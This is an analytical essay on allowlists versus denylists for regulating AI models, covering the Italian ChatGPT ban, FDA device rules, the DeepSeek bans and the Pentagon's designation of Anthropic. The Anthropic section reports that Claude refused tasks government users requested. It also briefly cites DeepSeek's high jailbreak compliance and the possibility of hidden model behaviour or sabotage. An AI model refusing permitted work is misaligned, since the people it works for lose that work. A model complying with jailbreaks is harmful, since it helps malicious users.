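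Comparing agreements by the same country helps a little, although each figure averages both partners. Singapore's positive-list agreement with Korea improved 62.0% of market access commitments, and its negative-list agreement with the United States improved 63.8%. The similarity supports Adlung and Mamdouh, but Japan's record doesn't. Its six positive-list agreements improved between 16% and 46% of these commitments, while its two negative-list agreements, with Chile and Mexico, improved 57% and 58%. Japan's partners also differed, so the type of list may not explain the gap. A better test would follow one country as it changes its method, as econometric studies of China's negative list for foreign investment do.

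The stronger evidence for political will comes from the GATS itself, where results varied widely under the same method. In the first round of negotiations, 13% of members promised to open some sector further by a set date. In the telecom negotiations that ended in 1997, 60% did. Among countries that joined the WTO between 1996 and 2012, 90% did, probably because existing members could demand it as a condition of joining.

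Adlung and Mamdouh concede that a negative list might open more than a government intended, because ministries may not realise that a treaty affects them. They don't consider this a good reason to choose a negative list, but it means the choice of list matters when officials overlook something. Mistakes are common. Studies that Adlung and Mamdouh cite found that nearly 20% of GATS commitments didn't fully follow the rules for writing them.

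The default matters much more for AI models than for services trade. Negotiators can discuss all 155 subsectors before they sign, so few are left undecided, but a regulator can't discuss every AI model. Political will can determine how strictly officials treat the models they examine, but the default rule applies to all the others.

### Where the comparison fails

Trade lists bind governments, while AI lists bind the companies and people who deploy models. A model missing from an AI allowlist is illegal, but a sector missing from a positive list may still be open to foreign companies, because the government has only declined to promise to keep it open. Governments often leave such sectors open. Adlung and Mamdouh cite an estimate that GATS commitments were about 2.3 times as restrictive as the rules governments actually applied.

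A positive list therefore resembles an allowlist in form, but it mainly preserves the regulator's freedom. A government with a negative list can lose the power to restrict a service by forgetting to reserve it, whereas an AI regulator with a denylist can still ban a model it has overlooked. This makes a denylist less risky for the regulator than a negative list is for a trade ministry, at least for hosted models.

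These agreements are also judged by how much trade they allow, not by whether the services are safe. A government can open a sector and still regulate it. The UK government's *Annex II Explanatory Notes* to its agreement with Australia, for example, state that zoning rules that treat everyone alike don't count as limits on market access. The number of sectors a country has opened therefore doesn't show how many dangerous services it has let in. Mistakes also have different consequences. The United States had to negotiate compensation for its gambling entry, but a government that fails to ban a dangerous AI model may face a disaster that it can't undo.

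Trade lists could limit what an AI regulator may do to foreign models. In 1994 the United States opened "computer and related services" to foreign suppliers, except for airline reservation systems. The negotiators did not have large language models in mind, but after *China–Publications* a panel might well decide that the words cover a foreign company's hosted model. A ban on that model could then count as a limit of zero, as a ban on gambling services did, and the government would have to defend it under one of the treaty's exceptions, such as the one for security.

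## Measured effects of bans and approval rules on innovation

Trade agreements are weak evidence about the effect of a list, because the countries that chose one method differ from those that chose the other. Economists can learn more when a government changes a rule for some people or products but not for similar ones. They measure how much each group changes over the same period and treat the difference as the effect of the rule change. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the rule stayed the same.

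### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI paused ChatGPT after discovering a bug that let users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. OpenAI blocked Italian users on March 31 and restored their access on April 28, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

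The ChatGPT ban was a denylist decision about one hosted model, and it took effect within about a day. Hardly anyone expected it, so users and investors had not prepared, which makes its effects easier to measure. But ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers who belonged to a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program. This was a drop of only 1.2 percentage points, because few programmers release anything on a given day. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and the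 drop in releases disappeared after two days.

A year later the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and looks at four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors, and cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. Coding models have improved so much since then that this result doesn't show how a ban would affect novices today.

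Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks among 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that it cut coding activity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most output, the opposite of the earlier result. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their objection is fair, but their own measure is crude because about 90% of the activity they count is saved code changes, so a programmer who saves more often appears more productive.

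They also report that code reviews and discussions rose by 9.6% after ChatGPT returned. Their equation measures this rise against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so something other than its return probably contributed. Of the three papers, *Beyond Code* has the best time span for measuring the effect of a month-long ban, but its estimate of 6.4% is uncertain.

### Share prices during the ban

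*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. It classified companies in information and professional services as highly exposed to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT could help with many of their employees' tasks. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in the exposed Italian companies did 8.7% worse than the comparison predicted. On the same basis, shares in young Italian companies did 6.8% worse than those in older ones, and shares in small companies did 7.1% worse than those in large ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

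More than half of the 8.7% comes from the comparison group. Exposed companies elsewhere in Europe beat unexposed ones by 4.7% in those weeks, while exposed Italian companies fell about 4% behind other Italian companies. The estimate also gives large companies more weight, so a few of them could have driven it. Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether exposed Italian companies react more to bad national news, and found no such reaction when Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in August 2022.

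The loss is larger than one month's use of a chatbot could be worth. A company priced at 20 times its yearly profit earns about 0.4% of its value in a month, so even losing all of that month's profit couldn't explain a fall of 4%, let alone 8.7%. The exposed companies' shares also didn't noticeably recover in the two months after the ban ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because they feared more regulation. If so, much of the loss came from the ban's unpredictability, and a denylist regulator could reduce such losses by publishing its criteria and warning developers before it acts.

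Their evidence on financial analysts has a better comparison, between analysts in Italy and foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The likelihood that the Italian group issued a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9%. A later version of the work, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also used software that detects AI-written text. It found that the Italian analysts' use of AI had declined, so the ban did stop some professionals from using the chatbot.

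### Getting round a block

Other Italians tried to get around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Google's 100-point index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Over that week, about 10% more Italians used a version of the anonymity network Tor that is hard to block. Many employers forbid these tools on work computers, so the ban probably restricted companies more than individuals.

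Longer blocks have failed too. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looks for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. It uses a classifier trained to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve". By August 2023 about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries.

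The higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean that blocking increased use, because many scientists there don't work in English and have more to gain from a chatbot that polishes their writing. Use was still higher in the restricted countries when the study compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language. These countries may differ in other ways, and the classifier will have made mistakes, but the block clearly didn't keep scientists from using the model.

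The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 allowed a test with a far stronger model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts the pull requests, or proposed code changes, opened by 302 developers. They averaged 4.8 each per day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

The share of pull requests that mentioned Claude fell from 16.5% in the three days after release to 6.7% during the suspension, the same as before the release. Developers may have gone back to their earlier tools. The control developers' activity fell throughout, partly because of how the researchers sampled them, so the study has no reliable comparison group. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how difficult or valuable the work was.

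Even so, this is close to the loss that a short review would cause. The benefit B in the earlier formula is only what a new model adds to the models people already have. That addition may be small for ordinary programming over a few weeks, even when the new model is much better on tests, but it could be much larger for work that only the new model can do.

### Approval times for medical devices

Bans on finished products can't show whether approval discourages companies from developing new ones. The best evidence on that comes from medical devices, which the FDA has regulated in three classes since 1976:

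- Class III, for high-risk devices, generally requires approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, this cost an average of $75 million.
- Class II, for moderate risk, usually requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The survey put the average cost at $24 million.
- Class I, for low risk, generally requires only that the company register its facility.

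Classes II and III are allowlists of different strictness, while Class I is closer to a denylist.

The first company to sell a new type of high-risk device waits longer for approval than the companies that follow it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) puts the difference at 7.2 months, or 34%, which implies a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the followers. The delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies are less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they find this cost harder to bear.

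Technological novelty explains little of the difference. Approval is faster once the FDA has published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers wait longer partly because officials are still working out what to require. Pioneers and followers may differ in other ways, so the FDA may not be responsible for all of the 7.2 months. An AI regulator could still shorten the wait for the first model with a new ability by publishing the tests for that ability before anyone applies.

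### Moving devices to lighter review

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved existing types of device to a lower class. Rogers compared these types with three control groups: types with similar earlier records, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. Before the changes, the reclassified types and the matched controls had similar trends.

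| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Change of rule | Stricter approval to lighter approval | Approval to registration |
| Device types | 12 | 56 |
| Patents | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but not significant with the preferred controls |
| New companies filing patents | Up 164% to 284% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Safety | No consistent change | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

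Of the two moves, the one to Class I is closer to replacing an allowlist with a denylist, and it had the smaller and less certain effect on innovation. Most of the measured gain came from making approval cheaper rather than abolishing it, so a legislature worried about AI innovation may get much of the benefit by simplifying the review.

Some of the large percentage increases start from very low numbers. With the move to Class II, for example, the number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600%, but from only 0.1 a year for each type of device. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, restated the results of an earlier version in absolute terms: each type moved to Class II gained about 2.3 new devices a year, roughly 30% of them from new entrants. Fiedler also described the injury results for this group as somewhat noisy, with mixed signs.

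Hospitalisations fell after the move to Class I, even though nobody had to review the devices any more. Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given companies a defence in court, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which had more assets to lose, improved safety more than small ones. When the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, the companies already lacked this defence, and safety didn't measurably change.

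This fits Shavell's theory that liability works best against companies that can pay. It also means removing review did not in itself make devices safer. An AI regulator shouldn't expect the same improvement from ending approval unless approval had been protecting developers from lawsuits, and even then, small developers might not respond much.

The main weakness of the safety result is that the FDA chose to move device types with relatively few reported injuries, so the result doesn't apply to the more dangerous types it didn't move. For the move from Class III to Class II, Rogers's preferred estimate is a sizeable rise in hospitalisations, but the rise isn't statistically significant.

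In Rogers's fitted results, reclassification improved safety for older types of device and worsened it for newer ones. For the move to Class II, the effect was zero at about 30 years after a type was introduced, and for the move to Class I, at about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to scattered results. Age is also a proxy for how well engineers understand the ways a product can fail. No large language model is close to 30 years old, and each generation can fail in ways its predecessors couldn't.

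### Stents in the United States and Europe

Europe's lighter review of a newer and riskier product, the coronary stent, gave patients more choice and earlier access, but their doctors knew less about the stents. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the US and EU markets for these small tubes, which hold arteries open. American rules required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, while European rules required only that it was safe. About 85% of the stents that reached the US market had been through a published clinical trial, compared with 20% in the EU, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute.

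Grennan and Town used these differences to model what patients gain from testing and lose from delay. They couldn't distinguish the American policy from the best possible one, but they found that the EU would have gained from more testing. In a summary for LSE, they estimated that the best trials before sale would last 16 to 17 months or more beyond what the EU then required. Better monitoring after sale could bring further gains under either system.

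Their result depends on their model as well as their data, and they warn against applying it to products unlike stents. But it is compatible with Rogers's, because testing before sale is worth more when doctors know little about a product and less when they have used that type of product for decades. For AI, this supports strict review of models with new and dangerous abilities and light review of models that resemble familiar ones.

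### China's negative list for foreign investment

China made the same switch for foreign investment. Foreign companies once needed approval for each investment. In 2013 the government opened a free-trade zone in Shanghai where they needed approval only for investments in activities on a negative list, and filed a record for the rest. It extended this approach to the whole country in 2016.

The zone's first list had 190 entries. The government cut this to 139 in 2014 and 122 in 2015, when the list also covered new zones elsewhere. The zones' list had 95 entries in 2017, 45 in 2018 and 27 in 2021. A separate national list fell from 48 entries in 2018 to 29 in 2024.

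These numbers show that a government can start with a long list and shorten it as it becomes more confident. But they are a poor measure of openness because officials can merge two entries into one, and a single entry can cover a small activity or a whole industry.

The effect of the new default is also hard to isolate. The government was shortening the list at the same time, and it put the zones in promising places and gave them other advantages, such as simpler customs rules. A comparison of cities with and without a zone therefore captures all of these factors together. Even an estimate that isolated the default would measure its effect on investment, not whether companies invent more or their products are safe.

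### Who pays for delay

Most studies of companies find that young, small or inexperienced ones suffer more. During the Italian ban, the shares of young and small companies did worse. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. The 850% figure is high partly because those companies had submitted very little before.

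In Rogers's data, company size was not correlated with prior experience with the FDA. Exempting small AI developers from review would therefore not help some of the companies that find review hardest, including large companies applying for the first time. Clear guidelines and application support would help both small developers and large first-time applicants.

Delay also harms users, but how much depends on what else they can use. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban. If the authority had blocked every AI coding tool, programmers would probably have lost more than 6.4% of their output. An allowlist that applies to existing models from its first day could remove most of them at once, whereas users can keep working with the approved models if only a single new one is delayed.

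### Between a four-week ban and a 50-year-old approval system

The measured effects of the bans are roughly a lower limit on the harm an allowlist would do. The bans lasted weeks, users had substitutes, and the developers had already built the models. An allowlist would last for years, and some developers would decide not to build a model because of it.

The device studies include this loss, because companies had decades to adapt to the FDA's rules. On Rogers's lowest estimate, moving from Class III to Class II raised patents and device submissions by 140%, which implies that the stricter rule had prevented about 58% of those that would otherwise have been filed. Suppose an approval rule for AI models prevented the same share of both safe and dangerous models, and each missing safe model would have been worth $200 million a month for a year. In the earlier worked example, the time a ban must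 take before an allowlist becomes the better choice would rise from 3.75 months to about 17. A denylist would be much better for most hosted models, but an allowlist would still be better for an open-weight model that took 24 months to remove from use.

This is probably too pessimistic about allowlists, because developers would tend to abandon their less valuable models, and Class III approval cost companies 15 times the $5 million that the example assumes for a review. But the Class III figures may understate the harm from delay. Devices often sell for many years, so a pioneer can absorb an extra 7.2 months, whereas an AI model might be obsolete by then.

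The evidence is weakest on how much harm each rule prevents. None of the studies of the Italian ban measured whether it protected anyone's privacy. The device studies measure injuries, but these usually happen to one patient at a time, and manufacturers have to report the serious ones. A dangerous AI model could harm many people at once, and investigators might never trace the harm to the model. A fall in reported incidents after a change in AI rules would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a similar fall after a change in device rules.

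## AI models banned by name

Several governments have banned an AI model or its developer by name. Most of these bans cover only the government's own computers and contractors, and few are more than two years old. These bans are good evidence of how officials write and enforce denylists, but weak evidence of whether denylists prevent harm.

### The first bans on DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1. Its free app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, soon topped download charts in many countries. Within four weeks of the release, Italy, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek in some way.

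Most of these restrictions applied to government computers. South Korea's government was worried about data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia imposed restrictions, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to ban DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices.

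Virginia's ban rests on the governor's authority over executive agencies. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), signed on February 11, bars state employees and contractors from using the DeepSeek app, or any other application DeepSeek developed, on state equipment. It also bars everyone from using these applications over the state's wireless networks. Anyone who had already installed the app on a state device had until the next day to delete it. This kind of ban is easy to enforce because the state can block an app on devices and networks it controls.

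Virginia's governor said that the Chinese government might access user data, that data was transmitted unencrypted, and that studies had found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak and unable to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. The data problems come from the app, but the weak safeguards come from the model. Because the order names only applications that DeepSeek developed, a Virginia official could probably use the same weights through an American cloud company. The prompts would then stay out of China, but the model would be just as easy to jailbreak.

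Italy and South Korea also restricted the app for the public, using data protection law. The Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, as it had ordered OpenAI to do in 2023. OpenAI had made changes in response, but DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on February 15 at the regulator's request and resumed them on April 28, after revising its privacy policy. People who already had the app could keep using it. Neither country stopped anyone from downloading the weights.

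### How the United States bars a supplier

The US federal government took much longer to act as a whole. Some agencies blocked DeepSeek at their own discretion in 2025, including the Commerce Department, as Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, recounts. A general ban for civilian agencies came only in July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The procedure under this law has five steps:

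1. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several agencies, assesses a supplier and recommends an order.
2. The council notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object.
3. One of three officials decides: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, or the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
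4. The official issues an exclusion order, which stops purchases, a removal order, which takes existing products out of use, or both.
5. Officials review the order at least once a year, and the supplier can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

An exclusion order can apply to suppliers at any level of a contract's supply chain, and a removal order can cover systems that contractors run for the government (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

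The first public order came in September 2025, almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence barred Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from intelligence agency purchases, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The National Law Review notes that the order gave no reason. Other companies therefore can't learn from it what to avoid, and outsiders can't judge whether it was a mistake.

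### The DeepSeek order

The DHS order of July 24, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length, names DeepSeek, its affiliates and all their products. It also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order required civilian agencies to stop buying all of these and remove them immediately. It exempts national security systems and those that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025.

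The reference to third-party products makes this entry much broader than Virginia's. The table compares how the two orders and the state bills would treat four products. Kimi and Qwen are open-weight models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| | Virginia's order | Georgia and Kansas bills | DHS order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
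| American product that runs a fine-tuned DeepSeek model | Probably allowed | Unclear | Banned |
| Kimi or Qwen | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

Read literally, the DHS wording could cover a program that an engineer wrote with help from DeepSeek's chatbot, even though the program contains no part of the model. A more sensible reading would cover only products that run a DeepSeek model or one derived from it. The National Law Review raises a similar doubt about what counts as a contractor's prohibited "use" of a barred product.

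An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing for an exception within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception.

If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, but DHS didn't publish the order in the Federal Register until October 20. A company that sold the government software containing a DeepSeek model might have learned of the ban four weeks after its customer's deadline to request an exception. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't specify how to count the 60 days. If they began at publication, agencies have until December 19. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing an entry on the day it takes effect.

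Contractors have to find out whether the order affects them. Since December 2023, new federal contracts have included a clause forbidding them to supply or use products covered by an applicable order. They must search SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months and report any barred product they find. DHS has since adopted a streamlined version of these rules.

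A contractor can easily search the website, but an entry for DeepSeek doesn't list the products that other companies have built on its models. The contractor therefore has to ask each of its software suppliers, who may have to ask theirs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that these third-party products are a major tracking challenge.

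DHS gave several reasons for the ban. DeepSeek's servers are in China, whose laws give the government wide access to company data. The service collects personal information and may track users, and researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

Only the last reason applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own servers, and DHS presented it as a possibility. The government had better evidence about the models from tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

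There are still practical reasons to ban the weights. An agency can't easily rule out hidden behaviour in a model, and removing everything from DeepSeek is simpler than checking where each copy runs. But these reasons apply equally to other Chinese open-weight models. Johnson notes that the order names only DeepSeek, although security officials have also worried about Moonshot and Alibaba. An agency could therefore replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi and still comply fully with the order.

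### Approved lists for government AI tools

Federal agencies mostly use allowlists to choose AI tools for their own staff. They generally need a security authorisation under the FedRAMP programme before they put government data in a cloud service. Some also list the AI tools that employees may use. In 2023, for example, DHS conditionally approved a few commercial products, including ChatGPT and Claude 2. Lists that name versions go out of date quickly, as this one did when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024.

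The DeepSeek order also applies to these lists, so civilian agencies need an exception to approve DeepSeek. The ban changed little for agencies that had never approved it, but it matters more for any agency that had approved an American product without knowing that it ran on a DeepSeek model. An allowlist of products prevents this only if applicants must name the underlying model on the application form and the agency checks the answer.

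In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a standard clause for companies selling it AI. According to LexBlog, the clause would set requirements for where the AI comes from, how the seller uses data and manages changes, and how well the product performs. It would also make the seller responsible for the compliance of the AI company whose model it uses. The clause names no approved or banned models, so a model update doesn't make it obsolete. But like the DeepSeek order, it relies on sellers to know what their suppliers are doing.

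### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

GSA's proposed clause would also override an AI company's own terms of service. Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had a dispute over such terms. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The department wanted looser terms, Anthropic refused, and months of negotiations failed.

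In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, according to JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. In March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

One of the two laws was the 2018 act that DHS later used against DeepSeek. The Pentagon relied on a part of the act that lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own procurement without a recommendation from the interagency council. So the officials who had failed to get the contract they wanted from a supplier also decided whether to list it.

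The Pentagon argued, with some evidence, that Anthropic's restrictions could make military operations fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the court's opinion that Claude had more than once refused tasks government users asked for, and that the two sides disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety, and said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

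Two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the other law as unlawful retaliation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her view, the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

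On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term it considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the act. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's ruling remained in effect and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

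Comparing the scope of a denylist entry with the danger officials describe can reveal misuse. If Claude might refuse a task during an operation, the Pentagon has a reason to keep it out of military systems, including those that contractors build. That risk doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for payroll, or the Department of Agriculture from using it at all. By this test, the designation that survived is defensible, but the two wider bans look like punishment.

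The surviving designation also sets a worrying precedent. Other AI developers restrict how customers may use their models, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably list them after a similar dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the department. A developer might also drop a safeguard to protect its government contracts, which would make its products more dangerous.

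Under an allowlist, hostile officials could have hurt Anthropic simply by not approving its models. Because the Pentagon instead had to issue a decision, Anthropic had something specific to challenge in court, and it got rulings within about six months. But the appeals court was reluctant to second-guess the government on military risks, so the right to sue is a limited safeguard when officials cite national security.

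### Chinese models on the open market

The DHS order doesn't prohibit companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, but experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence software companies and cloud providers. A company that sells to both the government and private customers may find it easier to drop DeepSeek than to maintain two versions of its product.

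The United States has held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List used in export controls. A listing would limit the company's access to American chips and other controlled technology, which could slow its development of new models. It would not stop Americans from using the company's models, including existing ones.

In July 2026 the debate turned to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and to Chinese open-weight models in general. Whether a ban makes sense depends on which danger it is supposed to prevent:

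- **Data going to China.** This is a reason to ban the Chinese companies' hosted services. A company that runs Kimi on its own servers doesn't have to send Moonshot anything.
- **Hidden flaws or sabotage.** This is a reason to keep the models out of power stations, telecom networks and government systems, where a failure would do the most harm. It is a weaker reason to stop a student from using one.
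- **Misuse by criminals.** A ban would have little effect on people who can download the weights from abroad.
- **Copying of American models.** In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models in order to train their own. A ban would reduce the American market for the copies, but it wouldn't stop the copying.
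- **Dependence.** American companies could come to rely on Chinese models as rural carriers relied on Huawei. This is a reason to act early, though keeping records of who uses the models may be enough at first.

None of these dangers makes a strong case for banning the weights everywhere. Part of the burden would fall on American developers who use Chinese models as a cheap starting point. In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it hadn't mentioned at launch. A ban would have forced it to rebuild the product on another model. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since Cursor's customers had no easy way to know which model they were using.

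Banning only Kimi K3 would achieve even less if DeepSeek and Qwen have similar abilities, because Kimi K3 would then add little harm of its own. The government would have to ban the whole category of Chinese models, as the FCC did with foreign routers, and then decide whether an American model trained from Chinese weights counts as one.

In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). If the restrictions cover published weights, Americans could lose access to future Chinese models even without a US ban, though they would keep the ones they already have.

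### Banned uses and restricted models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a denylist of uses, which has applied to the public and private sectors since February 2025. It prohibits, for example:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment;
- inferring the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons;
- collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras indiscriminately to build a face recognition database;
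- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.

The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has exceptions, such as searching for a missing person. National authorities enforce the list, and the maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This list prohibits uses of AI rather than models. The fictional company Norfield could sell its model Tern in Europe, but an employer there couldn't use it to judge from video whether staff were angry. Regulators don't need to decide which models are derived from Tern, because the rule is the same for every model. Violations are harder to detect, since the prohibited use may happen inside a company that has no reason to report it. A list of prohibited uses also adds no protection against a criminal who uses Tern to attack an electricity grid,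 because the attack is already illegal.

Since August 2, 2026, the Act has separately allowed the European Commission to test a general-purpose model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before issuing an order, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

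General-purpose models don't need the European Commission's approval before release, so in this respect the EU AI Act works like a denylist. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training reaches 10^25 operations. The Commission therefore knows about the largest models without searching for them, which removes one weakness of an ordinary denylist. A recall still wouldn't retrieve copies of an open-weight model that Europeans had already downloaded.

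### Performance on the four tests

There is no public estimate of what the DeepSeek bans cost. Blocking an app on government devices must be cheap, but tracing a model through several layers of suppliers could be expensive for a government that buys as much software as the United States does. The time taken is easier to measure: Virginia banned DeepSeek 22 days after the release of R1, while DHS took 18 months. If R1 had been dangerous, an 18-month delay would have far exceeded the 3.75 months at which an allowlist becomes the better choice under the invented figures used earlier. Virginia and DHS had the same basic concern about data, so the difference in timing probably reflects procedure more than evidence. A denylist meant to stop dangerous models would need an emergency procedure that bans a model first and reviews it fully afterwards.

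**Effect on innovation.** Government employees who lost access to DeepSeek could use other models, so the direct loss was probably small. Anthropic's reported loss of billions of dollars is much larger, but competitors will have won some of that business, so society lost less than Anthropic did. The greater harm may come from what other developers learn from the case, especially if they decide that refusing a government customer is too risky.

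An entry that names a company also covers its new releases. When DeepSeek released another model in April 2026, Virginia didn't have to amend its order to keep that model's app off state devices. But the order doesn't appear to cover DeepSeek's weights when another company hosts them. The DHS order does cover that case, but it depends on suppliers to disclose what they use. Contractors have a strong reason to be honest because they can lose government business. A ban on the general public would also have to deal with people who have nothing to lose by hiding a model.

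**Fit with safety evaluation.** The Pentagon based its listing on how Anthropic restricted its model, and DHS based its order mainly on where DeepSeek keeps data. Neither had to measure whether the model could help someone carry out an attack, which made the decisions easier to reach but also means that better test results wouldn't get DeepSeek off the list. South Korea was clearer about what DeepSeek had to do. It asked for specific changes to how the company handled data and allowed new downloads once DeepSeek had made them. A regulator could do the same for a dangerous model by naming the test it failed and the result it needs, provided that the test is reliable and the developer still controls the model.

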